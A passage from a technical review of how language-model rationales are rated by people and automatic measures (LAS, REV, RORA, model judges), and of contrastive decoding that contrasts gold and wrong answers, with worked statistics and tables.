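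A direct comparison of GPT-3's explanations under the two prompts gave the same result. Raters preferred explanations from the researchers' prompt to those from the other prompt by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. The 115 examples took little work and improved greedy explanations without changing the decoding rule. When rationales are poor, rewriting the examples is probably worth trying before anything more complicated.

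Raters can prefer one explanation to another even if neither is good, so Wiegreffe and colleagues also collected ratings of separate qualities. A "no" counts as −1 and a "yes" as 1, so a mean of 0.1 means that about 55% of the votes were "yes", not 10%. The percentages below are converted from the published means, which are rounded to one decimal, so they can be off by two or three points.

| Explanations | New information | Supports the answer | Acceptable |
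|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, commonsense | 0.1 (55%) | 0.5 (75%) | 0.5 (75%) |
| CoS-E | 0.1 (55%) | −0.3 (35%) | −0.9 (5%) |
| ECQA | 0.6 (80%) | 0.7 (85%) | 0.1 (55%) |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | 0.1 (55%) | −0.1 (45%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| e-SNLI | 0.2 (60%) | 0.2 (60%) | 0.7 (85%) |

For the commonsense questions, the 75% for support covers only votes from raters who had already found new information in the explanation. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that only about four votes in ten found GPT-3's explanation both new and relevant. The paper calls the spreads around these means standard errors, but values such as 0.6 can only be standard deviations. With 250 explanations, a standard deviation of 0.6 gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap between GPT-3 and ECQA on new information is far too large to be due to chance.

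Whether raters accepted an explanation had surprisingly little to do with whether it added new information or supported the answer. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two ratings put items in the same order, with 0 for no relation and 1 for the same order. Across all five sets of explanations, acceptability had a correlation of 0.05 with new information, 0.22 with support, 0.17 with truth and 0.31 with grammar. The figure for new information is low partly because raters hardly agreed on that rating, which limits how high the correlation can be. But raters also seem to accept explanations for other reasons. ECQA did best on new information and support, yet only about 55% of the votes accepted its explanations. Many were ungrammatical, and they also argued against wrong choices that raters couldn't see.

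The acceptability instructions were also lenient. Raters were to accept an explanation if part of it was sufficient, even if the rest was nonsensical. A high acceptance rate therefore does not show that rationales are grounded in the gold answer, and a study of training data should ask raters directly whether each rationale supports that answer.

GPT-3 generally explained questions about equally well whether or not it had answered them correctly by itself, but support was also an exception to this. Raters voted "yes" on support about 85% of the time for commonsense questions it had got right, compared with 65% for those it had got wrong. On the sentence pairs, the difference was smaller and went the other way.

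Saha and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty with a later version of GPT-3, also under greedy decoding. The task was to decide which of two things a blank in a sentence refers to. Explanations had to be general rules about X and Y that did not name either option, so a model could not score well on support by repeating the answer. On easy sentences, people's rules and GPT-3's supported the answer about equally well. On hard ones, people's win rate was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. In one hard sentence, a bookcase won't go through a door because it isn't narrow enough. GPT-3's rule was "If X is not narrow enough, then Y can't get through", in which the wrong object gets stuck. Raters also agreed less about support on hard items, with an alpha of 0.43 against 0.51. A sample of mostly easy questions would therefore make a generator look better, and the raters more reliable,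 than they are where rationales matter most.

### Was the improvement from contrastive decoding real?

The figures from Wang and colleagues come from two different models, so they cannot show an improvement from the pilot to the later study. In the pilot, GPT-3 wrote 100 rationales for questions from StrategyQA. Of these, 42% added nothing new and 37% did not justify the answer, but with so few rationales, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. In the later study, three people rated rationales that GPT-NeoX wrote for the same dataset, using either greedy decoding or one of two versions of contrastive decoding. These contrast the gold answer with either an empty answer or a wrong one.

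| Decoding | Grammatical | New information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive, empty answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Fleiss' kappa was 0.26. If this single figure pools all three questions, agreement on support alone could be lower.

The paper describes the sample as "100 rationales generated by different decoding strategies", which could mean 100 per method or 100 in total. It also does not explain how the three votes were combined into one score. Some arithmetic on the published scores shows that both omissions affect how much readers can conclude from the table.

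Assume 100 rationales per method and one yes/no verdict for each. The standard error of the difference between greedy decoding (0.48) and contrastive decoding with a wrong answer (0.63) is then:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{100} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The difference of 0.15 is about 2.2 standard errors, slightly more than the usual threshold of 1.96. With an empty answer, the difference of 0.10 is only 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is stronger for the gain in new information from contrasting with a wrong answer, which is 2.8 standard errors.

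If the 100 rationales were divided among the three methods, the 2.2 falls to 1.2. That division is less likely, because 33 rationales with one verdict each cannot produce a grammaticality score of 0.99, although averaged votes could. If the scores are averages of all three votes and the kappa of 0.26 applies to support, the averages are less noisy, and the 2.2 rises to about 3. So the result for support could be anything from weak to fairly solid. Contrasting with a wrong answer probably helped, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

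A new study should be larger. It needs about 170 rationales per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.48 and 0.63 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 390 to detect one between 0.48 and 0.58. With three raters at Wiegreffe and colleagues' rates, these samples would cost about $255 and $585.

These numbers assume that each method explains different questions. Fewer rationales are needed if both methods explain the same questions and we count those where the verdicts on the two rationales differ. Suppose that only the new method's rationale supports the answer on 25 of every 100 questions, and only the old method's on 10. The difference is still 0.15, but about 120 questions are enough, or 240 rationales instead of 340. Wang and colleagues' appendix shows rationales from all three methods for the same questions, so comparing the raters' votes question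 by question may give stronger evidence than comparing the published averages.

### Support and truth are separate questions

The appendix lists examples in which raters scored contrastive decoding above greedy decoding. These examples favour contrastive decoding, but they still show which flaws the three questions do and don't detect.

One question is whether frost would be unusual in Texas in September. The greedy rationale is that frost can occur in Texas in September but is unusual, which is grammatical but explains nothing. The contrastive decoding rationale added that frost usually occurs in winter. This is new, true and relevant, so the rationale deserved its higher rating.

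Another question is whether the paper the US Constitution is written on would offend PETA, an animal rights group. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote that the Constitution protects animal rights, which is false and would be a reason for PETA to like it. Contrastive decoding again produced a clearly better rationale, that the Constitution is written on an animal product (parchment is made from animal skin).

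In a more awkward example, the question is whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, and the gold answer is no. The greedy rationale compares the calories in a dozen pickles with a person's daily needs, which has little to do with blood pressure. When the comparison prompt contained the wrong answer, the model wrote about sodium instead, which is much more relevant. It gave the recommended daily intake as 2,400 mg and the amount in a dozen pickles as about 0.5 g. That is only about a fifth of the recommended intake, which would suggest that the pickles are fairly harmless. But the 0.5 g figure is almost certainly wrong, since a single large dill pickle can contain more sodium than that.

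A rater who sees "sodium", "hypertension" and the correct conclusion could easily mark this rationale as supporting the answer, although strictly only its topic does, not its numbers. Wang and colleagues did not ask raters whether rationales were true, so their table can't show whether contrastive decoding produced more false statements along with more relevant ones. This matters because a model that has to write something specific has more chances to get it wrong.

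In *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, Braun and Kunz (2024) had three raters judge a random sample of 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 had given for its own predictions about sentence pairs. The raters found that 96.8% supported the predicted label but only 86.3% were factually correct, so at least one explanation in ten supported its label with something false. They agreed much more about support (kappa 0.858) than about truth (0.287). A rater can check support from the text alone, but judging truth can require knowledge the rater doesn't have. When rationales contain many factual claims, it makes sense to let raters look things up and to pay them for the extra time.

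### When nearly every rationale passes

With newer models, ratings can be so close to the maximum that they don't show whether one version is better. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for versions with further training. The students were also told to ignore external knowledge and alternative answers, which makes high scores easier to get.

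Models still write vacuous rationales, though. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), two people rated 300 explanations of why a law did or did not apply to a court case. The bad explanations often paraphrased the law without using any details of the case, which is like restating the question. This happened even though the sample contained only correct predictions.

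If a trial batch scores close to the maximum, harder questions will separate the methods better than more raters will. The other option is to show raters two rationales side by side. If raters who have a preference choose the better method 60% of the time, about 200 questions with a clear winner give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison has to be specific, so raters should choose the text that gives the better reason for the gold answer, not the one they like more. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers chose between texts from reasoning and non-reasoning models, and their agreement on which kind was better was almost zero (average alpha 0.048).

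## Measuring support for the answer automatically

CommonsenseQA, the dataset used for GPT-3's commonsense explanations, has roughly 8,000 training questions. At the rates Wiegreffe and colleagues paid, collecting three ratings for one rationale per question would cost about $6,000. Automatic measures are much cheaper, and most of them assume that a rationale supporting an answer should make that answer easier for a reader to predict.

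### Simulatability and label leakage

The reader is usually a simulator, a separate model that tries to predict the answer from the question, with or without the rationale. The simplest measure of support is the gain in its accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(q, r \to a^*) - \text{Acc}(q \to a^*)$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* the rationale and *a\** the gold answer. If the simulator gets 60% of the answers right from the questions alone and 80% with the rationales, the gain is 20 percentage points. A single rationale scores 1 if the simulator is right only with it, −1 if the simulator is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 is weak evidence about a rationale's quality, because even an excellent rationale scores 0 when the question is easy enough for the simulator to answer without it.

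A worse problem with the gain is label leakage, where a rationale gives away the answer by stating it. One of Wang and colleagues' questions is whether workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks. The greedy rationale begins "Workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks", adds that chopsticks are used in China, and repeats the first sentence as its conclusion. A simulator can copy the answer from the first or last sentence, so this rationale would probably score as well as one that says the headquarters is in Japan.

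Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction known as LAS. They run the simulator once more with only the rationale. If it still predicts the answer, the rationale counts as leaking. They then compute the mean gain separately for the *n*₀ rationales that do not leak and the *n*₁ that do, and give the two means equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k}\big(\mathbb{1}[a_i \mid q_i, r_i] - \mathbb{1}[a_i \mid q_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

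Each 𝟙 is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from what follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of the rationales leak and gain 30 points on average, while the rest gain nothing. The plain mean is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, and LAS is (30 + 0)/2 = 15. In the original version, *aᵢ* is the explaining model's own answer. If a teacher has the gold answer in its prompt, that answer is the natural target.

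The adjustment can reverse which explanations score higher. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was right 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people and 92.3% of the time with those from a model that explained an answer it had already chosen. But the LAS was 14.7 points for the people's explanations and −1.3 for the model's.

LAS limits the weight of leaking rationales, but they can still raise the score. One model explained the answer "exhaustion" with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which scored 1 although it leaks. LAS also gives the leaking and nonleaking groups equal weight, so when nearly all rationales leak, the few that don't have a large effect on the score. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. At e-SNLI's rate, about 30 rationales in a set of 1,000 would determine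 half the score. On yes/no questions, a simulator that guesses from the rationale alone is right half the time, and each lucky guess puts a rationale in the leaking group.

To check the measure, three of the authors did the simulator's task on 600 items. Their results and the model's had a rank correlation of 0.53 on leakage but only 0.29 on the score for each item. Crowdworkers' quality ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so leakage may mislead human raters as well as the simulator.

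### Greedy decoding against people and contrastive decoding

Wang and colleagues used simulators built on T5-large to compare four sources of rationales: people, greedy decoding, and contrastive decoding with an empty or a wrong answer in the comparison prompt. They call the score LAS, but the formula Wang and colleagues print is the plain gain, with no separate groups for leaking and non-leaking rationales. Only their code could settle which of the two produced the numbers, and until someone confirms the adjustment it is safer to read them as plain gains. An early version of *SCOTT* gives the values:

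| Dataset | People | Greedy | Contrastive, empty answer | Contrastive, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.5 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| StrategyQA | 15.2 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| CREAK (true/false claims) | 15.7 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| QASC (eight-choice science questions) | 45.6 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

On all four datasets, both contrastive variants score higher than greedy decoding, and the variant that uses a wrong answer scores higher than the one that uses an empty answer. The text of both the early and final versions of the paper also states that greedy rationales are less consistent with the answer than human ones. The values support this claim for the two multiple-choice datasets but contradict it for the two with only two possible answers.

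StrategyQA shows why the contradiction may not mean much. Its human explanations list relevant facts and usually leave the conclusion to the reader, as with the seedless cucumbers, while the teacher's rationales tend to end with "Thus" and the answer. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) computed the same plain gain on StrategyQA with a smaller simulator. The gain was 13.8 points for the human facts and 37.6 for a bare restatement of the question with the answer filled in, compared with 33.0 for the best contrastive variant. The simulators and test questions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a rationale clearly doesn't need to give a reason to produce a high gain on this dataset.

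There is also some circularity in using this measure to judge contrastive decoding. By Bayes' rule, the words it favours are the ones from which a reader can infer the gold answer rather than a wrong one, *a′*:

$$\frac{P(a^* \mid q, r)}{P(a' \mid q, r)} = \frac{P(r \mid q, a^*)}{P(r \mid q, a')} \times \frac{P(a^* \mid q)}{P(a' \mid q)}$$

Contrastive decoding raises the middle ratio, and a simulator's accuracy depends on something close to the left-hand one. A method can raise these ratios by giving a better reason or by stating the answer more bluntly, and we would expect the gains in the table either way. The human ratings are therefore more useful evidence, despite the small sample. They put the three decoding methods in the same order on StrategyQA.

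Anyone who uses the plain gain can at least delete the concluding sentence from every rationale before running the simulator. This is easy and treats human and generated rationales more alike, though it would not have helped with the Nissan rationale, which also opens with the answer.

### REV: information beyond a restatement

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares a rationale with a vacuous one, *b*, instead of the earlier baseline of no rationale. A program builds *b* from the question and the answer. If the question asks where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", *b* is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

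They train two evaluators on human rationales. One, *g′*, predicts the answer from *b* alone, and the other, *g*, from *b* and the rationale together. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities they give to the answer *y*:

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

Suppose *g′* gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If the rationale says that mushrooms rot quickly unless they are cold, and *g* gives 0.8, REV is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A rationale that repeats *b* leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores 0. One about mushrooms growing in forests might lower it to 0.3, which gives −0.51. A positive score means the rationale adds information that supports the answer, a score near zero means it is vacuous, and a negative score means it counts against the answer. The average score over a dataset estimates conditional 𝒱-information, which is the information about the answer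 that a given family of models can extract from *r* beyond what they can extract from *b*.

Human rationales had an average REV score of 0.79 in ECQA, the carefully made set of commonsense explanations, and 0.24 in CoS-E, which matches the two datasets' reputations. A model given the gold answers scored 0.41 on CoS-E, higher than the crowdworkers. Chen and colleagues also tested knowledge-base sentences that contained the answer but did not explain it, and these scored low too.

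One comparison of REV with human judgement used 230 ECQA questions. Raters judged rationales written by people, by a model given the gold answer, by a model that answered before explaining, and by a model that explained before answering. REV and the raters both ranked the sources in that order, while LAS and the plain gain swapped the last two.

They also scored the 250 commonsense explanations that GPT-3 wrote for Wiegreffe and colleagues. Treating a REV above zero as a sign of support matched the raters' verdict 80% of the time. However, a measure that approved every explanation might have come close to that figure, because raters had voted "yes" on support about three times in four. LAS was positive for only 35% of the explanations and the plain gain for 23%, but the comparison puts both at a disadvantage, because they can be positive only where the simulator gets the answer wrong without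 the explanation.

REV has a serious weakness on yes/no questions because its baseline *b* contains the answer. When "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" is always paired with "true" and "could not" with "false", *g′* can learn to read the answer from *b* and give it a probability of, say, 0.98. Even a perfect rationale could then score no more than −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. On StrategyQA, Jiang and colleagues found REV scores of −0.07 for GPT-4's rationales and −0.01 for those of Flan-T5 Large, a far weaker model, although raters strongly preferred GPT-4's.

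REV also depends on good human rationales to train its evaluators, and it does not measure whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues scored the rationales of GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA against each model's own answers. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and LaMDA 0.99, even though GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

### RORA: an evaluator that ignores leaked answers

RORA again uses no rationale as the baseline, but trains the evaluator to ignore words that merely give the answer away. In one example, the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human rationale is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." Adding "The answer is True." to that rationale should not change its score.

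The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a very small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words its predictions depend on most. A small model can hardly reason about horses, so it will rely on giveaways such as "True".
2. Make a copy of the training set for every possible answer, and have another model rewrite the giveaway words in each copy to fit that answer. In the copy for "false", the rationale ends "The answer is False", but the recorded answer to the question is still "true".
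3. Train the evaluator on all copies together, with a penalty if what it learns works better for one copy than for another. The word "True" now predicts the answer in one copy and not in the other, so the evaluator has to rely on the facts, which are the same in both.

A second model, trained without any rationale, supplies the baseline. The score is the average over the test set of

$$\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)$$

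where *x* is the question, Φ the evaluator and Θ the baseline model. Suppose Θ gives "true" a probability of 0.60. If the facts about people and horses raise it to 0.67, the score is ln(0.67/0.60) = 0.11. "The answer is True" on its own might raise it to 0.62 if the training has not removed the leak completely, for a score of 0.03.

These invented numbers are close to the real averages. Jiang and colleagues tested all four measures on StrategyQA with the human facts, the facts followed by the answer, a restatement, and the answer alone:

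| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Only RORA scores both sets with facts clearly above both sets without them, and adding the answer hardly changes its score. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale there leaks the answer, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. With DeBERTa, a stronger evaluator, RORA separated the sets further, scoring the facts at 0.381 and the restatement at 0.026.

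REV also worked well on ECQA, where each question has its own set of choices, scoring 0.284 for human rationales and 0.013 for restatements. The plain gain was nearly the same for both (0.425 and 0.402), and LAS was higher for the restatements. REV is therefore reasonable to use for multiple-choice questions but poorly suited to yes/no questions.

Human raters scored rationales from four models for each of 229 StrategyQA questions, on a scale from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (supports it with enough new information). RORA and the plain gain both ranked the models in the same order as the raters did, but this is an easy test because the four models were very unequal. Across individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, which is enough to compare two large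 sets of rationales but too little to decide which individual ones to discard.

RORA also takes the most work. Every new set of rationales needs its own rewritten copies and its own evaluator, and two settings have to be chosen carefully. If the threshold for giveaway words is too lax, restatements keep part of their score. If the penalty in the third step is too strong, the evaluator unlearns the facts along with the leaks, and every score falls towards zero. The results were stable over a fairly wide range between these extremes.

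### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to show a capable language model the question, the gold answer and the rationale, and ask whether the rationale supports the answer. This needs no training, and the model can answer the same questions as a human rater. Tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on how reliable it is.

The most favourable result comes from asking narrow questions. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with three experts, who spent an hour agreeing on their criteria and then answered five to nine yes/no questions about each explanation. GPT-4o gave the same answers 94.7% of the time on average, but 82.2% of the time for one type of explanation, which it judged more harshly than the experts did.

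*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge whether rationales about persuasive images were grounded. The model accepted 247 rationales, and a majority of human raters accepted 238 of those (96.4%). It also rejected 33 that the humans had accepted, so it would have kept about 88% of the rationales they considered good. This works well for training data if rationales are plentiful, since including a bad one does more harm than losing a good one. The model cost about $0.017 per rationale, compared with an estimated $0.60 for three human raters.

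Model judges agreed much less with people on broader questions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model judges' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average, partly because the annotators' scores hardly varied. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several models with one legal expert on whether passages taken from court documents were sufficient to explain the outcome. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, but 30 documents were too few for a reliable estimate, and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

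The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of question. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B largely agreed on which explanations were trustworthy (a correlation of 0.86), while Gemma3-27B's ratings had no relation to either model's. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with the human participants' ratings. The highest correlation was 0.507 (*p* = 0.093), which implies only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderately strong relation.

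A high correlation would not have been enough either. A judge that scores every rationale exactly one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on general answers and found that 36 had correlations of at least 0.80 with human scores. It then used kappa to identify which of those 36 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

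A judge can also act as a simulator. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a judge the rationale and a question about an image, but not the image or the correct answer, and had it predict the answer. Its predictions matched those of human annotators in 83.3% of 250 cases, and the answers of the model that wrote the rationales in 94.3%. Like any simulator's score, these figures can be high because the rationales state their answers.

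Before relying on a judge, it is worth having people rate 100 or 200 of the rationales it will evaluate, including enough bad ones to test whether it rejects them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) has a useful design for checking whether justifications affect a judge's ratings as they affect people's. Nineteen students and three models rated answers to mathematics problems, some with a justification and some without, and no student saw the same problem in both forms.

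### Which measure detects which fault

The table applies the measures to the four faults of a rationale, on the assumption that the target is the gold answer.

| Measure | Vacuous | Does not support the answer | False | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain | No, often scores it high | Only if it does not state the answer | No | No |
| LAS | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | No |
| REV | Yes for multiple choice, no for yes/no | Yes for multiple choice, no for yes/no | No | No |
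| RORA | Yes, as an average over a set | Yes, as an average over a set | No | No |
| Language model as judge | If asked about new information | If asked about support | If asked, and if it knows the facts | No |

A false rationale can score well on all four trained measures. The claim that vegans eat only raw food makes "no" easier to predict for the omelette question, and an evaluator is unlikely to penalize it unless it has learned that the claim is false. Only a judge or a person who checks the facts will catch the error. Testing for unfaithfulness requires a different experiment, because a simulator's prediction of the gold answer does not show how the model that wrote the rationale would have answered without it.

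## Decoding that contrasts the gold answer with a wrong one

Greedy decoding often chooses words that would be probable whatever the answer was. To avoid such words, Wang and colleagues ran the teacher twice at every step, once with the gold answer in the prompt and once with a perturbed answer, which was either empty or wrong.

### One step of the method

For the strawberry question, the first prompt contains the worked examples, the question and "The answer is no." The second is identical except that the answer is "yes" or missing. The rationale written so far follows both prompts. The model computes the probabilities of the next token for each prompt, and the program chooses the token with the highest score:

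$$t_i^* = \arg\max\left[\log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + \log\frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}\right]$$

Here *a′* is the perturbed answer, and the other symbols are the same as in the formula for greedy decoding. The first term is the greedy score. The second is positive if the token is more probable with the gold answer than with the perturbed one, and negative if less probable. The program then adds the chosen token to both texts and repeats the step.

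Suppose the candidates for the first word are "back" and "manual", with these invented probabilities:

| Token | With the gold answer | With the perturbed answer | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "back" | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.92 | −0.05 | −0.97 |
| "manual" | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Greedy decoding picks "back" because its probability is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for "manual". Contrastive decoding picks "manual" because it is five times as probable with the gold answer as with the perturbed one. When the perturbed answer was empty, Wang and colleagues' teacher model did begin its strawberry rationale with "Manual labor can cause back pain."

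### Improbable tokens and the cut-off

The ratio in the second term can be large even if both probabilities are tiny. A token with a probability of 0.001 under the gold answer and 0.000001 under the perturbed one scores −6.9 + 6.9 = 0, which is higher than the score for "back" but lower than the score for "manual". If the second probability were half as large, the token would score 0.69 and beat "manual" too. Nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are very improbable at any step, and a model's estimates for them are rough, so some will have large ratios by chance. One such token can spoil the rest of the rationale, because every later token depends on it.

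Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, the paper that Wang and colleagues built on, met the same problem. They contrasted a large model, the "expert", with a small one, the "amateur", and scored tokens by the ratio alone. In one example, "1961" was a sensible continuation, but the meaningless token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, although the expert gave it a probability of only three in a billion. Their solution was a plausibility cut-off. A token is a candidate only if the expert gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most probable token:

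$$P_{\text{expert}}(t) \ge 0.1 \times \max_w P_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

In the strawberry example, with the gold-answer prompt as the expert, the limit is 0.04. This keeps "back" and "manual" and removes the token with a probability of 0.001.

The cut-off also keeps the method from passing over obvious tokens. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio was almost zero, and worse continuations had higher ratios. The cut-off excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. If the top token's probability is above about 0.91, every other token is excluded and the program has to choose the top one. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, the text lost its fluency. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

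Wang and colleagues do not mention a cut-off, and their formula scores every token. Its first term gives some protection by lowering the scores of improbable tokens. "NetMessage" would score about −9, too low to be chosen. If both prompts make the same token almost certain, that token scores about 0, and another token can outscore it only if its probability with the perturbed answer is less than the square of its probability with the gold answer. That should be rare, and raters found the contrastive rationales nearly as grammatical as the greedy ones. The code may contain a cut-off that the paper leaves out. Anyone who implements the method should include one, since it needs no extra run of the model.

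### What the contrast favours

We can work out what kind of rationale the second term favours by adding it up over all the tokens. With an empty answer, assume that the second prompt gives the probability of the rationale *r* from the question alone. Leaving out the worked examples, which are the same in both prompts, the sum is:

$$\sum_i \log\frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})} = \log\frac{P(r \mid q, a^*)}{P(r \mid q)} = \log P(a^* \mid q, r) - \log P(a^* \mid q)$$

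The first step holds because multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The second step is Bayes' rule, which holds because the joint probability of the rationale and the gold answer equals both $P(a^* \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, a^*)$ and $P(r \mid q)\,P(a^* \mid q, r)$.

The last term, log P(*a\** | *q*), is fixed for a given question, so the sum is highest for the rationale from which the model could best recover the gold answer. The sum is called pointwise mutual information, and Li and colleagues note that contrasting a model with itself on less context maximizes it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for single tokens in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*.

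Label leakage raises this sum too. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 from the strawberry question alone. A sentence about bending down might raise that probability to 0.9, for a sum of ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. "The answer is no" would raise it to almost 1, for a higher sum of about 0.51.

In practice, the contrastive rationales often contained reasons, probably because the worked examples in the prompt give facts first, which makes a blunt answer an unlikely opening that the first term penalizes. Even so, the strawberry rationale written against the wrong answer has only one sentence about the spine, and its second sentence, which says that people with back pain "would not be able to pick strawberries", is mostly label leakage.

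The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent, as if they all came from a single table of how often each question, answer and rationale occur together. A language model computes each probability separately from the prompt it gets, and nothing in the calculation makes them agree. An empty answer also differs slightly from no answer. All the worked examples contain an answer, so the model may treat the gap as a mistake and continue in an unusual way. The equation therefore describes only approximately what the method favours. Because the program chooses one token at a time, it can also miss the rationale with the highest total score, just as greedy decoding can miss the most probable text.

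### Empty or wrong?

With a wrong answer in the second prompt, the sum becomes the change in the log odds of the gold answer against the wrong one. For a yes/no question on which the model starts at 0.6 for the gold answer, the two versions compare as follows:

| The rationale raises the gold answer to | Sum with an empty answer | Sum with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 4.19 |

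With an empty answer, the sum cannot exceed ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Once the rationale has made the answer fairly clear, the contrast has little further effect and the method behaves much like greedy decoding. The sum has no such limit with a wrong answer. This difference may explain why both the human raters and the simulators ranked rationales decoded with a wrong answer above those decoded with an empty one, and both above greedy decoding. But the contrast with a wrong answer also keeps pushing the model towards blunter statements of the conclusion after the rationale has given a good reason.

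For yes/no questions, the wrong answer is the opposite one. For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues picked one of the other choices at random, which can work poorly when that choice is close to the gold answer. For example, one question asks about the bladder after peeing, and the gold answer is "empty" because the urine has left. If the wrong answer is "full", words about urine leaving are much more probable with the gold answer, so the contrast favours them. If it is "collapsed", those words are about equally probable with both answers, so the contrast gives them no advantage and may favour less relevant words. Averaging the probabilities over all four wrong choices would reduce this problem, but it needs five runs of the model per token instead of two.

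The two-prompt version takes about twice as much computation as greedy decoding because it runs the same large model on both prompts. Many systems can process the prompts in parallel, so it may take less than twice as long. Access to the model is a harder limit, because the program needs each candidate token's probability under both prompts and has to add the same token to both texts. A service that returns only finished text does not allow this.

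Like greedy decoding, the rule produces one rationale per question. To get several, a program can turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and sample from them. Li and colleagues found that sampling gave somewhat lower quality than searching for the highest score (a MAUVE of 0.85 against 0.92).

### Contrasting a large model with a small one

The best evidence on how strong the contrast should be comes from a study that did not use gold answers at all. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, contrasted Meta's LLaMA models with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the same training data. The models had to find the answers themselves, writing their reasoning first. A setting β controls the strength of the contrast:

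$$\text{score} = (1+\beta)\log P_{\text{expert}} - \beta \log P_{\text{amateur}}$$

At β = 0 this is greedy decoding. At β = 1 it has the same form as Wang and colleagues' score, with the gold-answer prompt as the expert and the perturbed one as the amateur. O'Brien and Lewis also applied the cut-off of one tenth. The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in mathematics:

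| Strength of the contrast | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (greedy) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

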